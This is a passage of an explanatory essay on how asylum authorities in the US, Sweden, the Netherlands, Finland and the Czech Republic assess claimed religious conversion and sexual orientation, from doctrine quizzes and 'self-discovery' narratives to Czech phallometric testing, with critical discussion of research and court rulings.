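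Officials know this, and it can make them suspicious of good answers too. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, a British lawyers' body, told the parliamentary group that crib sheets hurt applicants either way, because officials could take wrong answers as proof of a false conversion and right ones as proof of memorising. Counting both against the applicant is inconsistent, as it was with Pride photographs. If a wrong answer makes a claim less likely to be genuine, a right answer must make it at least slightly more likely.

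### The American rule

Yose Rizal, an Indonesian, sought asylum in the United States because he feared persecution as a Christian. When asked about Christianity, he placed the crucifixion in Bethlehem and could not say which disciples wrote the New Testament, according to the law blog post *2nd Circuit Holds Asylum Applicant Need Not Have Religious Knowledge* (Religion Clause, 2006). He also said that Jesus prepared the Ten Commandments. These mistakes are worse than forgetting the date of Pentecost, and a British official might have thought them serious enough to count against him even under the lenient guidance.

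In *Rizal v. Gonzales* (2006), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set aside the immigration judge's refusal of Rizal's claim. The judge had apparently assumed that Rizal's account could not be believed because he lacked detailed knowledge of Christian doctrine. He had not assessed whether Rizal genuinely identified as a Christian, or whether other people in Indonesia saw him as one. Both affect the danger to Rizal more than his knowledge of the Gospels does, because people who attack Christians are unlikely to check how well their victims know scripture.

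Later that year, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2006) quoted its new rule in the case of a woman named Wang, whose judge had relied mainly on her failure to answer questions about the Pope and the Book of Genesis. The court repeated that "people can identify with a certain religion" without detailed knowledge of its doctrines.

An applicant can do well on a Bible quiz and still be refused asylum, as Chang Qiang Zhu was. Zhu, a Chinese Christian, faced questions about how the Apostle Paul had persecuted Christians and in what year Paul converted. The New Testament does not give the year, and scholars can only estimate it. The immigration judge found Zhu "hesitant" and "evasive". In 2014 the Second Circuit overturned the refusal, holding that the judge had broken the Rizal rule by expecting such detail and that Zhu had answered nearly everything correctly. According to Religion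 Clause's *2nd Circuit* (2014), the judge and the Board of Immigration Appeals also erred by not adequately considering Zhu's argument that China persecutes Christians as a general practice.

The test itself may have caused Zhu's hesitation. Christianity Today reports that his demeanour worsened only when the specific questions started. A difficult quiz can make an honest person look nervous, and an official judging demeanour may then treat that nervousness as separate evidence of lying.

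The ruling in Rizal binds immigration judges only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Zhu's judge sat in New York and quizzed him anyway, so the rule protected him only because he appealed.

### The religious impostor

In *Refugee Credibility Assessment and the "Religious Imposter" Problem*, the legal scholar Michael Kagan (2010) asked how officials could detect someone who pretends to have a faith to get asylum. He studied transcripts of 30 interviews in Egypt with Eritreans who said they had fled persecution as Pentecostals, members of a Protestant movement that stresses direct experience of the Holy Spirit. The transcripts are rare evidence of what officials ask, because most research relies on written decisions, which include only what the official chose to mention afterwards.

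Sixty-one per cent of the questions were closed, meaning an applicant could answer with yes, no or a single fact. In 12 of the 30 interviews, the official also raised a point of theology that didn't seem to fit. Kagan distinguished requests for clarification, which let the applicant explain, from disputes, in which the official argued back. Most of the questions were acceptable, but in a few interviews the official seemed to be contesting the applicant's religion. An interpreter can accidentally turn a request for clarification into a dispute by making a neutral question sound hostile.

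Kagan thought that quizzes and questions about inner belief both rested on weak logic. A quiz works only if sincere people know more than impostors, and an impostor who expects one can prepare. Questions about inner belief encourage the official to decide what real faith feels like. According to the Canadian Council for Refugees, a network of refugee organisations, a Canadian visa officer in Cairo had made a similar mistake with Eritrean applicants. She tested them on doctrine while knowing little about Eritrean Pentecostalism, and guessed what Pentecostals ought to know.

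Kagan proposes instead that officials look at the applicant through "the eye of the persecutor" and ask what could bring the person to a persecutor's attention. They might ask an Eritrean Pentecostal where the prayer group met, whether police had raided it and who else they had arrested, and what the neighbours knew. Officials can compare the answers with other reports from the country. The approach also fits the law on imputed characteristics.

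Courts have given this idea limited support. Selim, Korkman and colleagues (2022), in *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims*, suggest that judges worry about granting protection to people who face no real risk. That worry seems overstated, because an impostor whom no persecutor has noticed would also fail Kagan's test. A sincere believer whom no persecutor has noticed is a harder case. Her danger, like that of the married gay man who had told nobody, depends on how she will live after returning. To predict that, an official has to form some view of how much her faith matters to her, which Kagan's test does not assess.

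### When ignorance is suspicious

The Second Circuit still allowed knowledge questions where the evidence in a case gives a reason to expect the applicant to know the answers, and this is the best argument for keeping some of them.

Suppose two invented applicants, Daniel and Maryam, cannot name a single parable. Daniel says he assisted a pastor for six years and taught a weekly Bible class. Maryam says she attended a house church for four months and cannot read. Many genuine claimants with Maryam's history would fail too, so her failure is very little evidence of insincerity. Daniel's failure is considerable evidence against his account, because hardly anyone who had really taught that class for six years would be unable to describe one lesson.

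The question to Daniel, like a question to Todorovic about the bar in Belgrade, comes from his own story. It assumes only that people remember something of work they did every week. Open questions work better here than a list. Daniel could describe a class that went badly, or a passage his students kept asking about. Such answers would be harder to memorise from a magazine, and the official could follow them up.

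Passing a quiz still proves less than failing one, since a diligent impostor could read enough to sound like a teacher. The official also has to recognise a good answer, and the Home Office has conceded that its caseworkers often cannot. There is still a case for expecting a very basic minimum of knowledge, because a professed Christian who has no idea who Jesus was gives real reason for doubt, whatever his education. But Rizal's answers show how easily officials can disagree about what that minimum should be.

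### What the research covers

Selim and her colleagues searched for studies published since 2000 on how officials judge religious asylum claims, and kept 21 of the 27 potentially relevant ones. Most came from Western countries and analysed published court cases, which are not typical because courts tend to publish cases that raise something new. Only Kagan's study used interview transcripts.

Officials in these studies often relied on knowledge tests. Researchers repeatedly objected that the results depend on an applicant's age, gender and education, and on what a Western official expects a Christian to know. Interpreters made mistakes too, and in one study of Pentecostal applicants they confused verses, chapters and sections. Officials have also quizzed people who have no religion. In one case from the review, a secular humanist lost partly for knowing too little about Greek philosophers.

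Selim and colleagues conclude that knowledge tests are not a valid or reliable way to tell true claims from false ones. They are probably right, but none of the 21 studies had ground truth about which claims were true, so none measured how often a quiz gives the wrong result. The conclusion rests on cases that look badly decided and on arguments about how religion works, some of which have evidence behind them. The reviewers cite interviews with 124 refugees who had moved from Islam to Christianity. Some had been drawn in by friendship with Christians and had joined church activities before they held the beliefs. Such a convert might do badly on doctrine questions for months.

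Several of the reviewed studies recommend letting applicants explain in their own words what their religion means to them. This avoids the errors that trivia questions cause, but it favors applicants who are good at explaining themselves.

### The Swedish study of 619 converts

Sweden provides the largest set of figures. Many Afghans who applied for asylum there after 2015 became Christians, and by 2018 their churches were complaining that the Swedish Migration Agency did not believe the converts. Five Protestant free churches, led by the Pentecostals, commissioned their own inquiry, and the Scandinavian Human Rights Lawyers handled the legal part. The result was Gustin Bergström, Josefsson, Lindqvist and colleagues' *Konvertitutredningen* ("The Convert Inquiry", 2019).

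The team collected information from 76 congregations on 619 Afghans who had applied for asylum between 2015 and 2018 and had since joined one of those churches by baptism. Of these, 503 had cited their conversion as a ground, and 458 had received a decision by early 2019. The authorities had refused 310 of them, or 68 per cent, and accepted 148. The agency told the newspaper Dagen that it did not deport converts to Afghanistan. It considered the people it refused not to be converts, so the finding about sincerity decided the whole case.

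The authors consider a refusal rate of 68 per cent unreasonable because they count every baptised member as a genuine convert. They estimate that at most 71 of the 619, about 11 per cent, might not be sincere. These are 58 people whom the churches had trouble reaching and 13 whose cases mentioned no letter from a congregation. But a refused convert may flee to another country and lose touch with his church, and an impostor waiting for a decision has a reason to keep attending. The estimate therefore can't serve as ground truth, and without ground truth the refusal rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong.

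The differences between decision-makers are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on knowing who was sincere. Two congregations of similar size ran similar programmes in Persian, yet the authorities had refused 52 per cent of the converts in one and 84 per cent in the other. In the sample, the agency's Gothenburg office refused 80 per cent and its Jönköping office 44 per cent. The difference between congregations meets the stricter threshold that the researchers calculated to allow for running sixteen statistical tests. The difference between offices does not, so it is less certain.

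Swedish migration courts include lay judges nominated by political parties, and their votes are public. In 47 court decisions, lay judges from the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, voted to refuse asylum 93 per cent of the time, and those from the Left Party 15 per cent. If both groups heard a similar mix of cases, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 78 per cent, whatever share of the converts were sincere. The exact figures are uncertain because the numbers are small and lay judges on the same panel vote on the same applicant, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

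The team compared 42 refusals with 19 grants. The converts' accounts of their faith did not differ systematically between the two groups, but the agency's reasons did. The agency judged that successful applicants had reflected on their beliefs, and the team concluded that it was assessing intellectual ability instead of faith. The team used the agency's summaries of the interviews, not the transcripts, and the summaries could have left out differences in what applicants said. All 19 grants also came from Pentecostal congregations, while the refusals came from the whole sample.

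Rieder cites the Swedish study as a criticism of knowledge testing, but the study mainly criticises the demand for a thoughtful account of why and how someone came to believe. One of the refused converts had led Bible teaching for others and would presumably have passed any quiz. The agency accepted that he had taken part in Christian activities but still wanted evidence, in his own words, of a genuine conviction. An official who drops the trivia questions but asks for such an account can still favour educated people.

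### A coordinator for converts

Swedish churches kept asking for an outside review. According to a parliamentary motion by the Social Democrat Lars Eriksson, the agency's director-general had promised to end a type of question that the Christian Council of Sweden had criticised, and to train staff in matters of faith. The government also had the agency work on making its decisions more consistent, and the agency reported on this work in September 2025. In April 2026 the migration minister wrote to parliament that he trusted the agency and the courts to examine each case carefully (Riksdagen, 2026).

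On 28 August 2026 the government nonetheless announced a national coordinator for converts' cases. The social affairs minister, Jakob Forssmed, told the Christian newspaper Dagen that many asylum decisions had "caused great surprise" (Zetterman, 2026, *Regeringen har beslutat att tillsätta en konvertitsamordnare*). The post went to Dan Ericsson, a former member of parliament for Forssmed's party, the Christian Democrats.

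Dagen interviewed Ericsson a week later. Under the government's directive, *Nationell samordnare för frågor om religiös konversion i asylprocessen* (2026), he is to map how the asylum process treats religious conversion, but Dagen's headline described his task more ambitiously, as deciding whether converts' faith is genuine. He intends to listen to both the agency and the churches. He told Zetterman (2026), in *Uppdrag*, that the hard part is "how to judge a person's inner life and feelings".

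Ericsson must report by the end of December 2027. In Humanisten's *Även ateisters och humanisters asylärenden måste granskas* (2026), Ulf Gustafsson of the Swedish Humanist Association welcomed the review but feared that it would cover only Christians. He thinks the agency has improved, though it has in the past suggested that ex-Muslims could return safely if they hid their atheism. He points out that atheism has no dogmas on which an official could test an atheist.

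## Accounts of self-discovery in the Netherlands

Dutch officials also assess atheists, even though atheism may have no dogmas to test. They ask how the applicant stopped believing, what he was thinking at the time and what the change has meant to him. These questions come from *Bekeerlingen en afvalligen* (2022) ("Converts and Apostates"), a work instruction that the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) wrote to guide its staff.

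Accounts of self-discovery have often replaced quizzes. Applicants describe how they came to know that they were gay, or how they came to their faith, and an official decides whether the account sounds like real experience. One attraction is that nobody can publish the right answers. But the method separates true claims from false ones only if genuine claimants went through such a change, noticed it, and can describe it to a stranger better than an impostor can invent it. Dutch officials refused B, one of the three men in A, B and C, partly because he was vague about his feelings.

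### A process of awareness

In October 2015 the IND told its staff to give most weight to a gay applicant's own experiences, including how he had become aware of his orientation and accepted it. Staff were not to assume that every applicant had struggled inwardly before accepting it. But if he came from a country that rejected or punished homosexuality, they could expect him to have gone through a process of awareness, in which he had asked himself what it meant to differ from what society wanted, and this part of his account counted for more.

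This makes some sense, because a man who could go to prison for falling in love with another man has a reason to think about his sexuality that a man in Amsterdam lacks. But he also has reasons to avoid thinking about it, and the only words he knows for men like himself may be insults. If he regards sex with a male friend as just something that happens, unrelated to who he is, he may have no process of self-discovery to describe.

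Under the 2015 instruction, interviewers could still ask stereotyped questions. Failing to answer them was not enough by itself for an applicant to be disbelieved, but fitting the stereotype could count in an applicant's favour. If effeminate men are considered more credible for this reason, other men are at a disadvantage, even when no official writes that down.

For *Pride or Shame?* (2018), Sabine Jansen, a researcher at COC Netherlands, the main Dutch gay rights organisation, examined more than 200 case files to see how officials applied the rules. The main reason for refusal was that the IND did not believe the applicant's stated orientation. Officials expected applicants to describe how they had discovered their feelings and come to terms with them, and counted it against those who said little. Jansen concluded that these expectations were also stereotypes, about gay people's inner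 lives instead of their clothes or reading.

COC campaigns for gay applicants, and case files can't establish whether an applicant was gay, so the study can't show how many of the people refused were gay. It is better evidence of what officials were looking for, because they had to write down their reasons. In ECRE's *To be or not to be LGBTI asylum seeker in the Netherlands*, Jansen said policy in Britain, Sweden and Norway seemed to rest on similar stereotypes, though she had not done comparative research.

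### The search for an authentic story

The Dutch government accepted much of this criticism. Mark Harbers, then the junior justice minister, wrote to the lower house of parliament that he understood the complaint that the IND relied on "western" concepts and assumed every applicant could tell a good, psychologically grounded story. He said that awareness and self-acceptance would no longer be central, and that interviewers would ask more open questions about personal experiences and what they meant, so that applicants told as authentic a story as possible. The IND's revised instruction, *Horen en beslissen in zaken waarin lhbt-gerichtheid als asielmotief is aangevoerd* (2018), took effect on 1 July.

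That October, lawyers and COC told the newspaper Trouw that officials were still asking about "developing awareness" and "self-acceptance", according to DutchNews' *IND officials still assessing gay refugees from western viewpoint* (2018). In November the government told the Tweede Kamer that the IND would not ask applicants to describe a process of awareness or show that they had accepted themselves. It added that the terms might still appear in decisions and court cases.

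The expectation itself hardly changed. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government wrote that officials could still expect an applicant from a hostile country to have gone through a "(thinking) process" in which he asked himself what it meant to differ from what society and the law wanted. This sentence is the same as the one from 2015, except for the new name for the process, the mention of the law and some added words on how the applicant wished to live with the difference.

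The government told the Tweede Kamer that it did not regard such questions as stereotyping. Its position is partly reasonable, because the expectation comes from conditions in the applicant's country, not from a theory about gay people, and anyone who risks prison will probably think about the risk. But asking a man what it meant to be different assumes that he thought of himself as different, while asking how he avoided getting caught assumes only that he was in danger.

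The IND refused to cooperate with Jansen's follow-up study, *Pride or Shame?* (2022), which criticised both the newer instructions and the way officials used them. The government replied that the justice ministry's own research centre had found that the 2018 instruction encouraged a less stereotyped approach. Both findings could be true, because officials may ask better questions under the instruction but still judge the answers by the old standard.

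### The rules since June 2026

The IND's *Geloofwaardigheidsbeoordeling seksuele gerichtheid, genderidentiteit en/of genderexpressie* (2026) contains the current rules for gay applicants. Officials no longer expect any applicant to have had an inner struggle, though they may ask about one he mentions. The applicant first tells his story freely. The interviewer then asks mostly open questions, without a checklist or standard questionnaire, and makes allowance for people who aren't used to talking about their feelings. Before deciding, the official must consult a coordinator who specialises in these cases.

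Officials still give most weight to the applicant's own experience of his orientation, what it meant for the people around him, and how his story fits conditions in his country. They may also give weight to the process of discovery, if there was one, and to how he dealt with it. The condition "if there was one" is a change. Under the 2015 rules, officials were entitled to expect an applicant from a hostile country to describe such a process, so an account without one was incomplete. The current rules, at least as written, allow that he may not have had one.

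The IND withheld several passages from the published version, including one immediately after the description of what it gives most weight. Secrecy makes it harder for advisers to coach applicants, but it also prevents anyone outside the IND from checking whether the withheld passages still contain the old expectation.

### Difference, stigma, shame and harm

As an alternative to quizzes and sexual questions, the British barrister S. Chelvan proposed a sequence of questions about difference, stigma, shame and harm. The interviewer might begin by asking when the applicant first felt different from other children, a feeling that need not involve sex. Later questions cover how he learned that people disapproved, how their disapproval made him feel about himself, and what they did to him or would do if they found out.

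The UN refugee agency's 2012 guidelines likewise recommended asking about feelings of difference, stigma and shame rather than sexual practices, and the IND lists those guidelines among the sources for its own interview themes. Chelvan's sequence doesn't require the interviewer to know anything about gay life, and it ends with harm, the concern of refugee law.

Critics object that the model becomes a new template. Some gay people have never been ashamed, and some did not feel different until well into adulthood, perhaps after years of marriage. If an official expects all four elements, a true account can seem incomplete. An adviser can also quickly teach the four elements to an impostor.

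Chelvan replies that the model is a way to get applicants talking, not a checklist, so an applicant who reports no shame should not be disadvantaged. This is a good answer about the interview but a less convincing one about the decision, because an official who disbelieves an applicant has to give reasons, and the absence of shame is an easy one to give. Dutch experience supports the critics. The IND said in 2015 that its themes were not a checklist and that not everyone has an inner struggle, yet Jansen found that officials treated describing a process of self-acceptance much like a requirement.

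### What the IND asks of converts

For converts, Dutch officials consider the motives for the conversion and how it came about, the applicant's knowledge of the new faith, and his religious activities. They usually give the most weight to the motives and process. The applicant has to describe his life before the conversion, how he came across the new religion, why the old one no longer satisfied him and what has changed in his daily life. Officials may also ask what he misses about his old religion and what appeals to him less in the new one. These questions are useful because a coached applicant may have prepared only praise for the new religion, but the IND has published them, so advisers can prepare applicants to answer them.

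A convert needs to know his faith only in outline, but officials can expect more from someone who says that he attends Bible study or evangelises. On this sensible principle, more could be expected of Daniel, who said he had taught a weekly class, than of Maryam, who could not read. But the IND is mainly interested in what the knowledge means to the applicant. It asks what his activities mean to him too, and hopes that people with little schooling will find these easier to talk about.

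The IND distinguishes active conversion, in which someone investigates a religion and decides to adopt it, from passive conversion, which comes through something like a dream or a vision. *Assessing the Intangible* (Schouwstra, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, describes the same distinction in work by the scholar Van Saane, who considers passive conversion more likely among refugees, especially where people have little freedom to look into other religions. Passive converts still have to tell the IND why they gave the experience religious meaning and how they came to accept it.

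A weak account of one element does not necessarily defeat the claim if the applicant can explain the weakness and is convincing about the others. This is of limited help to people who can't explain how they came to believe, because knowledge and churchgoing cannot make up for a poor account of the process unless the applicant also speaks convincingly about what they mean to him. A man who knows his Bible and goes to church every Sunday but cannot talk about himself will do badly on all three elements.

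In its instruction, the IND says that officials judge whether it is plausible that an applicant's conversion rests on "a deep-rooted inner conviction", not whether he considers himself sincerely converted. A person could apparently be sincere and still fail. Schouwstra points out that elsewhere in the instruction the IND accepts that such a conviction need not be there at once, because faith can grow. Schouwstra also finds a Western Protestant bias in the instruction, which treats religion mainly as an individual's considered belief and gives less value to ritual and belonging.

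Stichting Gave, a Dutch Christian organisation that works with refugees, had made a similar complaint about an earlier version, saying that the IND overvalued thinking and ignored the social and emotional sides of conversion. The government disagreed in its answer to the Tweede Kamer. The 2022 text does list discontent with one's personal situation and feeling at home in a new religion as possible starting points. Decisions from Finland are more informative about how officials respond when an applicant gives such a reason.

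### The convert whom officials expect

The Finnish Immigration Service refused a Somali applicant who said he had learned that Christianity is a religion of peace and that in church everyone is one family. Officials concluded that he had gone to church "to experience a sense of community". They told an Iraqi that his interest had more to do with how Christians behave as a community than with the spiritual side of the religion. In another decision, they noted that a friend had chosen the applicant's church for him.

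These cases come from *Credibility assessment of religious conversion in the asylum process* (Blumgrund, 2023), a study of 48 decisions made between 2017 and 2019. The service granted 28 of the applications and refused 20. Nineteen of the refusals mentioned the applicant's relationship with a church, but officials wanted "profound reflection" and did not treat active membership as strengthening a claim.

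Knowledge of Christianity did not satisfy the officials either. One Iraqi described Christian doctrines and holidays well enough that they accepted he had taken classes and been baptized. He said that he had read the gospels and felt something happening inside him, but that he could not put his feelings into words. The officials called his account "superficial and non-specific". Blumgrund suggests that talk of love and forgiveness may sound naive to people who grew up in a Christian culture, but can mark a large change for someone raised in another religion.

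In two cases, officials also treated suspected crimes as evidence against the conversion. One Iranian had said that respect for others was the most important thing in Christianity, but was suspected of punching another asylum seeker in the face. This is weak evidence, because sincere Christians also sometimes act against their beliefs.

Blumgrund's main objection is theological. In mainstream Christian teaching, belonging to the church is part of the faith, and only God can separate true believers from the rest. An immigration service has no duty to adopt a church's theology, so the practical objection seems stronger. Some of the converts in the research that Selim and her colleagues reviewed were drawn in by friendship, and a test that treats friendship as the wrong motive will reject people like them.

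The Finnish officials had a legitimate concern that someone who attends church only for company might stop going after deportation, and would then be in less danger. But the depth of an applicant's reflection is a poor way to predict future behaviour. In one of the 28 grants, the service seemed to doubt the applicant's faith but protected him because it believed his account of threats and thought people at home would see him as a Christian.

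Blumgrund could not compare the grants with the refusals because the service explained its grants in fewer than ten sentences on average. Successful applicants may have given deeper accounts, or they may have met different officials.

Helge Aarsheim, a scholar of religion, compared Norwegian and Canadian cases in *Sincere and Reflected?* and described a "model convert" against whom officials measure applicants. Sincerity and reflection are different qualities. Many lifelong believers are sincere but have never reflected much on why they believe, and a careful impostor may have reflected a great deal on what to say.

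### Who can tell such a story

Talking to a stranger about one's inner development takes practice. People have usually had some if they have been to university, seen a therapist, or belong to a church where converts give testimony. A farmer who left school at nine may have had none, however strong his faith. Blumgrund points out that trauma and depression can leave people with only general memories, which makes a true account sound vague.

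The IND's general instruction on credibility assessment, *Geloofwaardigheidsbeoordeling (asiel)* (2026), requires officials to allow for an applicant's age, education and culture, and even for whether he had internet access. When asking about a political ideology, they can demand more from an educated adult than from a child. The applicant must still give a coherent and plausible account.

Such allowances make impostors harder to detect. If officials accept a thin account from a sincere but uneducated farmer, they will also accept one from an uneducated impostor, because they were relying on thinness to identify impostors. If they refuse both, they wrongly reject the farmer. The farmer's lack of schooling is a reason to rely less on his account, but it doesn't give officials any other evidence of his sincerity.

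Stock answers raise the same problem. They may come from a coach, or they may be all that a shy man can manage through an interpreter. When a gay applicant keeps giving them, the Dutch interviewer can rephrase the question but doesn't have to go on indefinitely, since the applicant still has to make his orientation plausible.

A moving account can lose its force on paper before anyone decides on the claim. Van Loon (2025), a student who interned at the IND, sat in on an interview in which an applicant told a conversion story, and vividly remembered how the person told it. When van Loon read the same story in the file a few days later, the manner of telling was lost. This may not make decisions much less accurate, since people are bad at detecting lies from manner, but it gives a further advantage to applicants whose words read well on paper.

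Dutch asylum decisions have become much faster since new European rules took effect in June 2026. According to Dagblad010's *Zorgen over zorgvuldigheid bij behandeling asielaanvragen door IND* (2026), applicants now have their preparatory talk with a lawyer only two days before the IND interview. That is very little time for someone who has never told anyone he is gay.

Still, letting people speak freely is much better than the Bible quiz. An open question reveals less about the answer the official wants. It also brings out facts that no official would think to ask about, such as a quarrel with a pastor or an aunt who found a letter. The interviewer can follow these up and compare them with other evidence, as with Todorovic's account of the bar in Belgrade. The problem arises when officials grade the account for depth, as if it were a performance.

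### Knowing why one believes

Officials who ask for motives also assume that honest people know their own, but psychologists have found many situations in which people don't. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

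In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When asked to explain their choice, many pointed to features of the face they had not chosen. In a later experiment, the same group secretly reversed people's answers to questions about moral issues. More than two-thirds of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many then argued for it.

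Memories of earlier beliefs are unreliable too. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked school students for their views on busing pupils to racially mixed schools. The students then discussed the subject with someone briefed to change their minds. Those who changed their views tended to remember having held the new ones all along. A convert whose memory works this way will understate how much his beliefs have changed, and an official comparing his life before and after his conversion may conclude that little changed.

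Genuine converts also learn from others how to tell their story. The sociologist James Beckford, who studied Jehovah's Witnesses in the 1970s, found that members' accounts of their conversion followed the movement's view of how conversion should happen. Such accounts would sound coached to an official who heard many of them.

None of these experiments involved a choice that could lead to someone losing his family or his life, and people presumably think harder about such choices. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about themselves, including what they feel now and many facts of their own past. They doubted people's explanations of why they think and act as they do, and similar doubts arise about an AI model's explanation of its own behaviour. A convert can probably say reliably that he prays, when he first entered a church and what his brother said when he found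 out. He is less reliable when he explains why Islam stopped satisfying him, which is the part of his account that Dutch officials usually weigh most heavily.

An honest applicant who has to guess at his motives may guess differently at a second interview, after another year of sermons and conversations. Officials tend to read such changes as signs of lying, but an impostor can avoid them by memorising one explanation and repeating it.

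## Phallometric testing in the Czech Republic

In a few asylum cases in the late 2000s, the Czech interior ministry sent people who said they were gay to a sexologist, who measured their sexual arousal while they watched erotic images. Sexologists call the method phallometry when they use it on men, because it measures blood flow to the penis. The test could appeal to officials who distrust applicants' stories, because it doesn't require schooling or an ability to explain one's feelings, and there are no answers to memorise.

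### What the examiner measures

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, describes two kinds of device. One is a thin ring filled with mercury, which the man wears around his penis. If the penis swells, the ring stretches and the thread of mercury gets thinner. This raises the mercury's electrical resistance, which a machine uses to measure the change in circumference. The other device, an airtight cylinder with an inflatable cuff at the base, measures changes in volume.

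Sergei Cherveda, who took the test and won asylum, described it in Radio Prague's *EU says Czech "arousal" test for gay asylum seekers*. He first filled in a questionnaire about his childhood, his sex life and whether he and his partner were faithful. Then he sat in a cubicle with the device attached and spent an hour watching a screen that showed women, men, children, sexual acts and landscapes. The landscapes presumably gave the examiner a neutral reading for comparison.

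*Controversy Surrounds Czech Use of Erection-Measurement Machine*, Puhl's report for the German magazine Der Spiegel, describes a similar examination of two Iranians, whom it calls Rahim and Karim. After they arrived at Prague airport in 2008, the ministry sent them to Ondřej Trojan, a physician and sex therapist in the city. Trojan questioned them and concluded that only phallometry could give hard evidence. Each man sat on a sofa, put a metal cuff on his penis and watched films, some with naked men and others with naked women. Trojan declared them both gay, and they were able to stay.

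Accounts differ on how examiners read the result. Ivo Procházka, a sexologist at Prague's Institute of Sexology, told The World (2010) that most people respond a little to any nude image. An examiner therefore has to compare a man's responses to men and to women, then check the result against a clinical examination. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which had information from the ministry, described a cruder rule in *Homophobia, transphobia and discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation and gender identity* (2010). The applicant watched heterosexual pornography, and if he did not react, the authorities considered his claim proven.

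The result can depend on which rule the examiner uses. A man who reacts to nothing produces no result if the examiner compares responses, but he passes under the cruder rule, whether he is gay or just terrified. A gay man who reacts slightly to any nude fails under the cruder rule. Bisexual men would tend to fail too, as FRA pointed out. Cherveda and the two Iranians saw images of both sexes, so the agency's description may have been incomplete.

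According to Puhl, the ministry also had a woman from Cameroon tested. The equivalent device for women is a tampon-sized probe that uses light to detect blood flow in the vagina. It is nearly useless for determining sexual orientation, because both straight and lesbian women respond strongly to images of either sex, according to research summarised in ORAM's *Testing Sexual Orientation* (2010). ORAM, a San Francisco organisation that represents refugees fleeing sexual and gender-based violence, campaigned against the Czech practice.

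### Freund and the conscripts

Kurt Freund, a Czech psychiatrist, developed phallometry in the 1950s for the Czechoslovak army. According to *Measuring Desire* (Waidzunas, 2009), the army believed that straight soldiers were obtaining psychiatric "homosexuality certificates" to escape service. Freund showed certificate applicants slides of nude men and women while a device measured their erections. He and his team then judged whether each man was mainly homosexual or heterosexual.

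According to Wellcome Collection, Freund also used the device to check whether his attempts to cure patients of homosexuality had worked. He later became one of the first in his field to argue that homosexuality was not an illness and needed no treatment. Helmore (1996), in *Obituary*, credits his theories with contributing to Czechoslovakia's 1961 decision to decriminalise homosexuality.

The army's problem closely resembled that of an asylum office. Gay men were exempt from service, nobody could see who qualified, and straight men had a reason to lie. Puhl suggests that Czech officials may have remembered the thousands of men who had avoided service this way. But a mistake had much less serious consequences in the army. A gay man who failed the test had to do military service, while a gay Iranian asylum seeker who failed could face deportation to a country that hangs men for homosexuality.

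### How the test entered asylum cases

According to UNHCR, the Czech authorities based phallometric testing on two general provisions of the Code of Administrative Procedure, which fills gaps in the Asylum Act, rather than on a law about phallometry. Section 51 lets officials use any suitable evidence that was not obtained unlawfully. Section 56 requires them to appoint a sworn expert when a decision depends on specialist knowledge they lack. On this reading, a man's sexual orientation was a technical fact that a sexologist could report on.

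Officials might propose the test when they found inconsistencies in an applicant's interview, and the applicant had to agree in writing. Vicenová (2011), the Czech ambassador to the EU, says in *Reaction of Ambassador Milena Vicenová* that an independent court expert always made the decision to use this method. This arrangement allowed both the ministry and the expert to avoid full responsibility, since the ministry had asked only for an expert opinion and the expert had only chosen a technique.

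The practice became widely known because of a case in Germany. An Iranian who had first sought asylum in the Czech Republic moved on to Germany. Germany planned to send him back under the Dublin II Regulation, the EU rules on which state had to handle an application. On 7 September 2009 an administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein halted the transfer. According to ORAM, which had the ruling translated, the court found that the Czech authorities ended an application if the applicant refused the test. The court concluded that he would face obstacles in getting his claim examined, and called the test's compatibility with human rights "very dubious".

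The court issued this interim order in an urgent procedure, so it did not have to decide whether phallometry was lawful. Reports differ about what had happened to the man. Radio Prague reported that he said he had undergone the test, while Puhl wrote that the Czechs had asked him to submit to it.

In late 2010, FRA described the case in a report on discrimination and said the Czech Republic was the only EU state known to use such a test. It doubted that the results were clear enough to count as evidence. It also thought the practice might breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits degrading treatment and protects private life.

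The ministry rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Pavel Novak, said in CBS News' *Czechs Defend Arousal Testing of Gay Refugees* that the tests had been used in fewer than ten cases, and only when no other way to verify a claim was possible. He said that a medical specialist had carried out every test, that the applicants had given written consent, and that everyone who passed had received asylum. But the government's human rights commissioner called the tests "undignified", according to BBC's *Czech gay asylum 'phallometric test' criticised by EU*.

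On 14 December 2010 the European Commission wrote to the Czech authorities asking them to explain the testing. Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner for home affairs, described the letter in an answer to the European Parliament, published in LGBTI Intergroup's *Response to the parliamentary question on phallometric testing* (2011). She said that the practice raised serious doubts under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, did not appear proportionate, and was especially inappropriate for people who had suffered persecution over their sexuality. In May 2011 she called it a "pure medieval method" on her blog, HuffPost reported. The Commission sent the Czech authorities a second warning that week.

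Vicenová replied two days after the blog post, accusing Malmström of distorting the truth by writing as if the tests were still going on and officials routinely imposed them on unwilling people.

### When the tests stopped

Vicenová wrote that the authorities had used phallometry in asylum cases only in 2008 and 2009. A ministry spokesman likewise told the press in May 2011 that nobody had used it since 2009. But in December 2010 the ministry had told Radio Prague that it had not used the test in the last two years, which would rule out all of 2009. That month, The Advocate's *"Gay Lie Detector" Doc in Scandal* (2010) reported that, according to the Czech government, there had been no tests since early 2010, so some could have taken place in the first weeks of that year.

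Magda Faltová of the Association for Integration and Migration, a Prague lawyers' and migrants' organisation, gave another account in Radio Prague's *EU criticizes degrading practice of sexual arousal testing for asylum seekers*. She said the ministry claimed to have used the test for three years, since 2007, and she understood that the testing had stopped after UNHCR intervened.

Journalists' paraphrases may explain some of these differences. None of the dates suggests that the tests continued into 2011, so Malmström seems to have been wrong to write about them in the present tense. Still, a ministry that had tested fewer than ten people should have been able to give the date of the last test.

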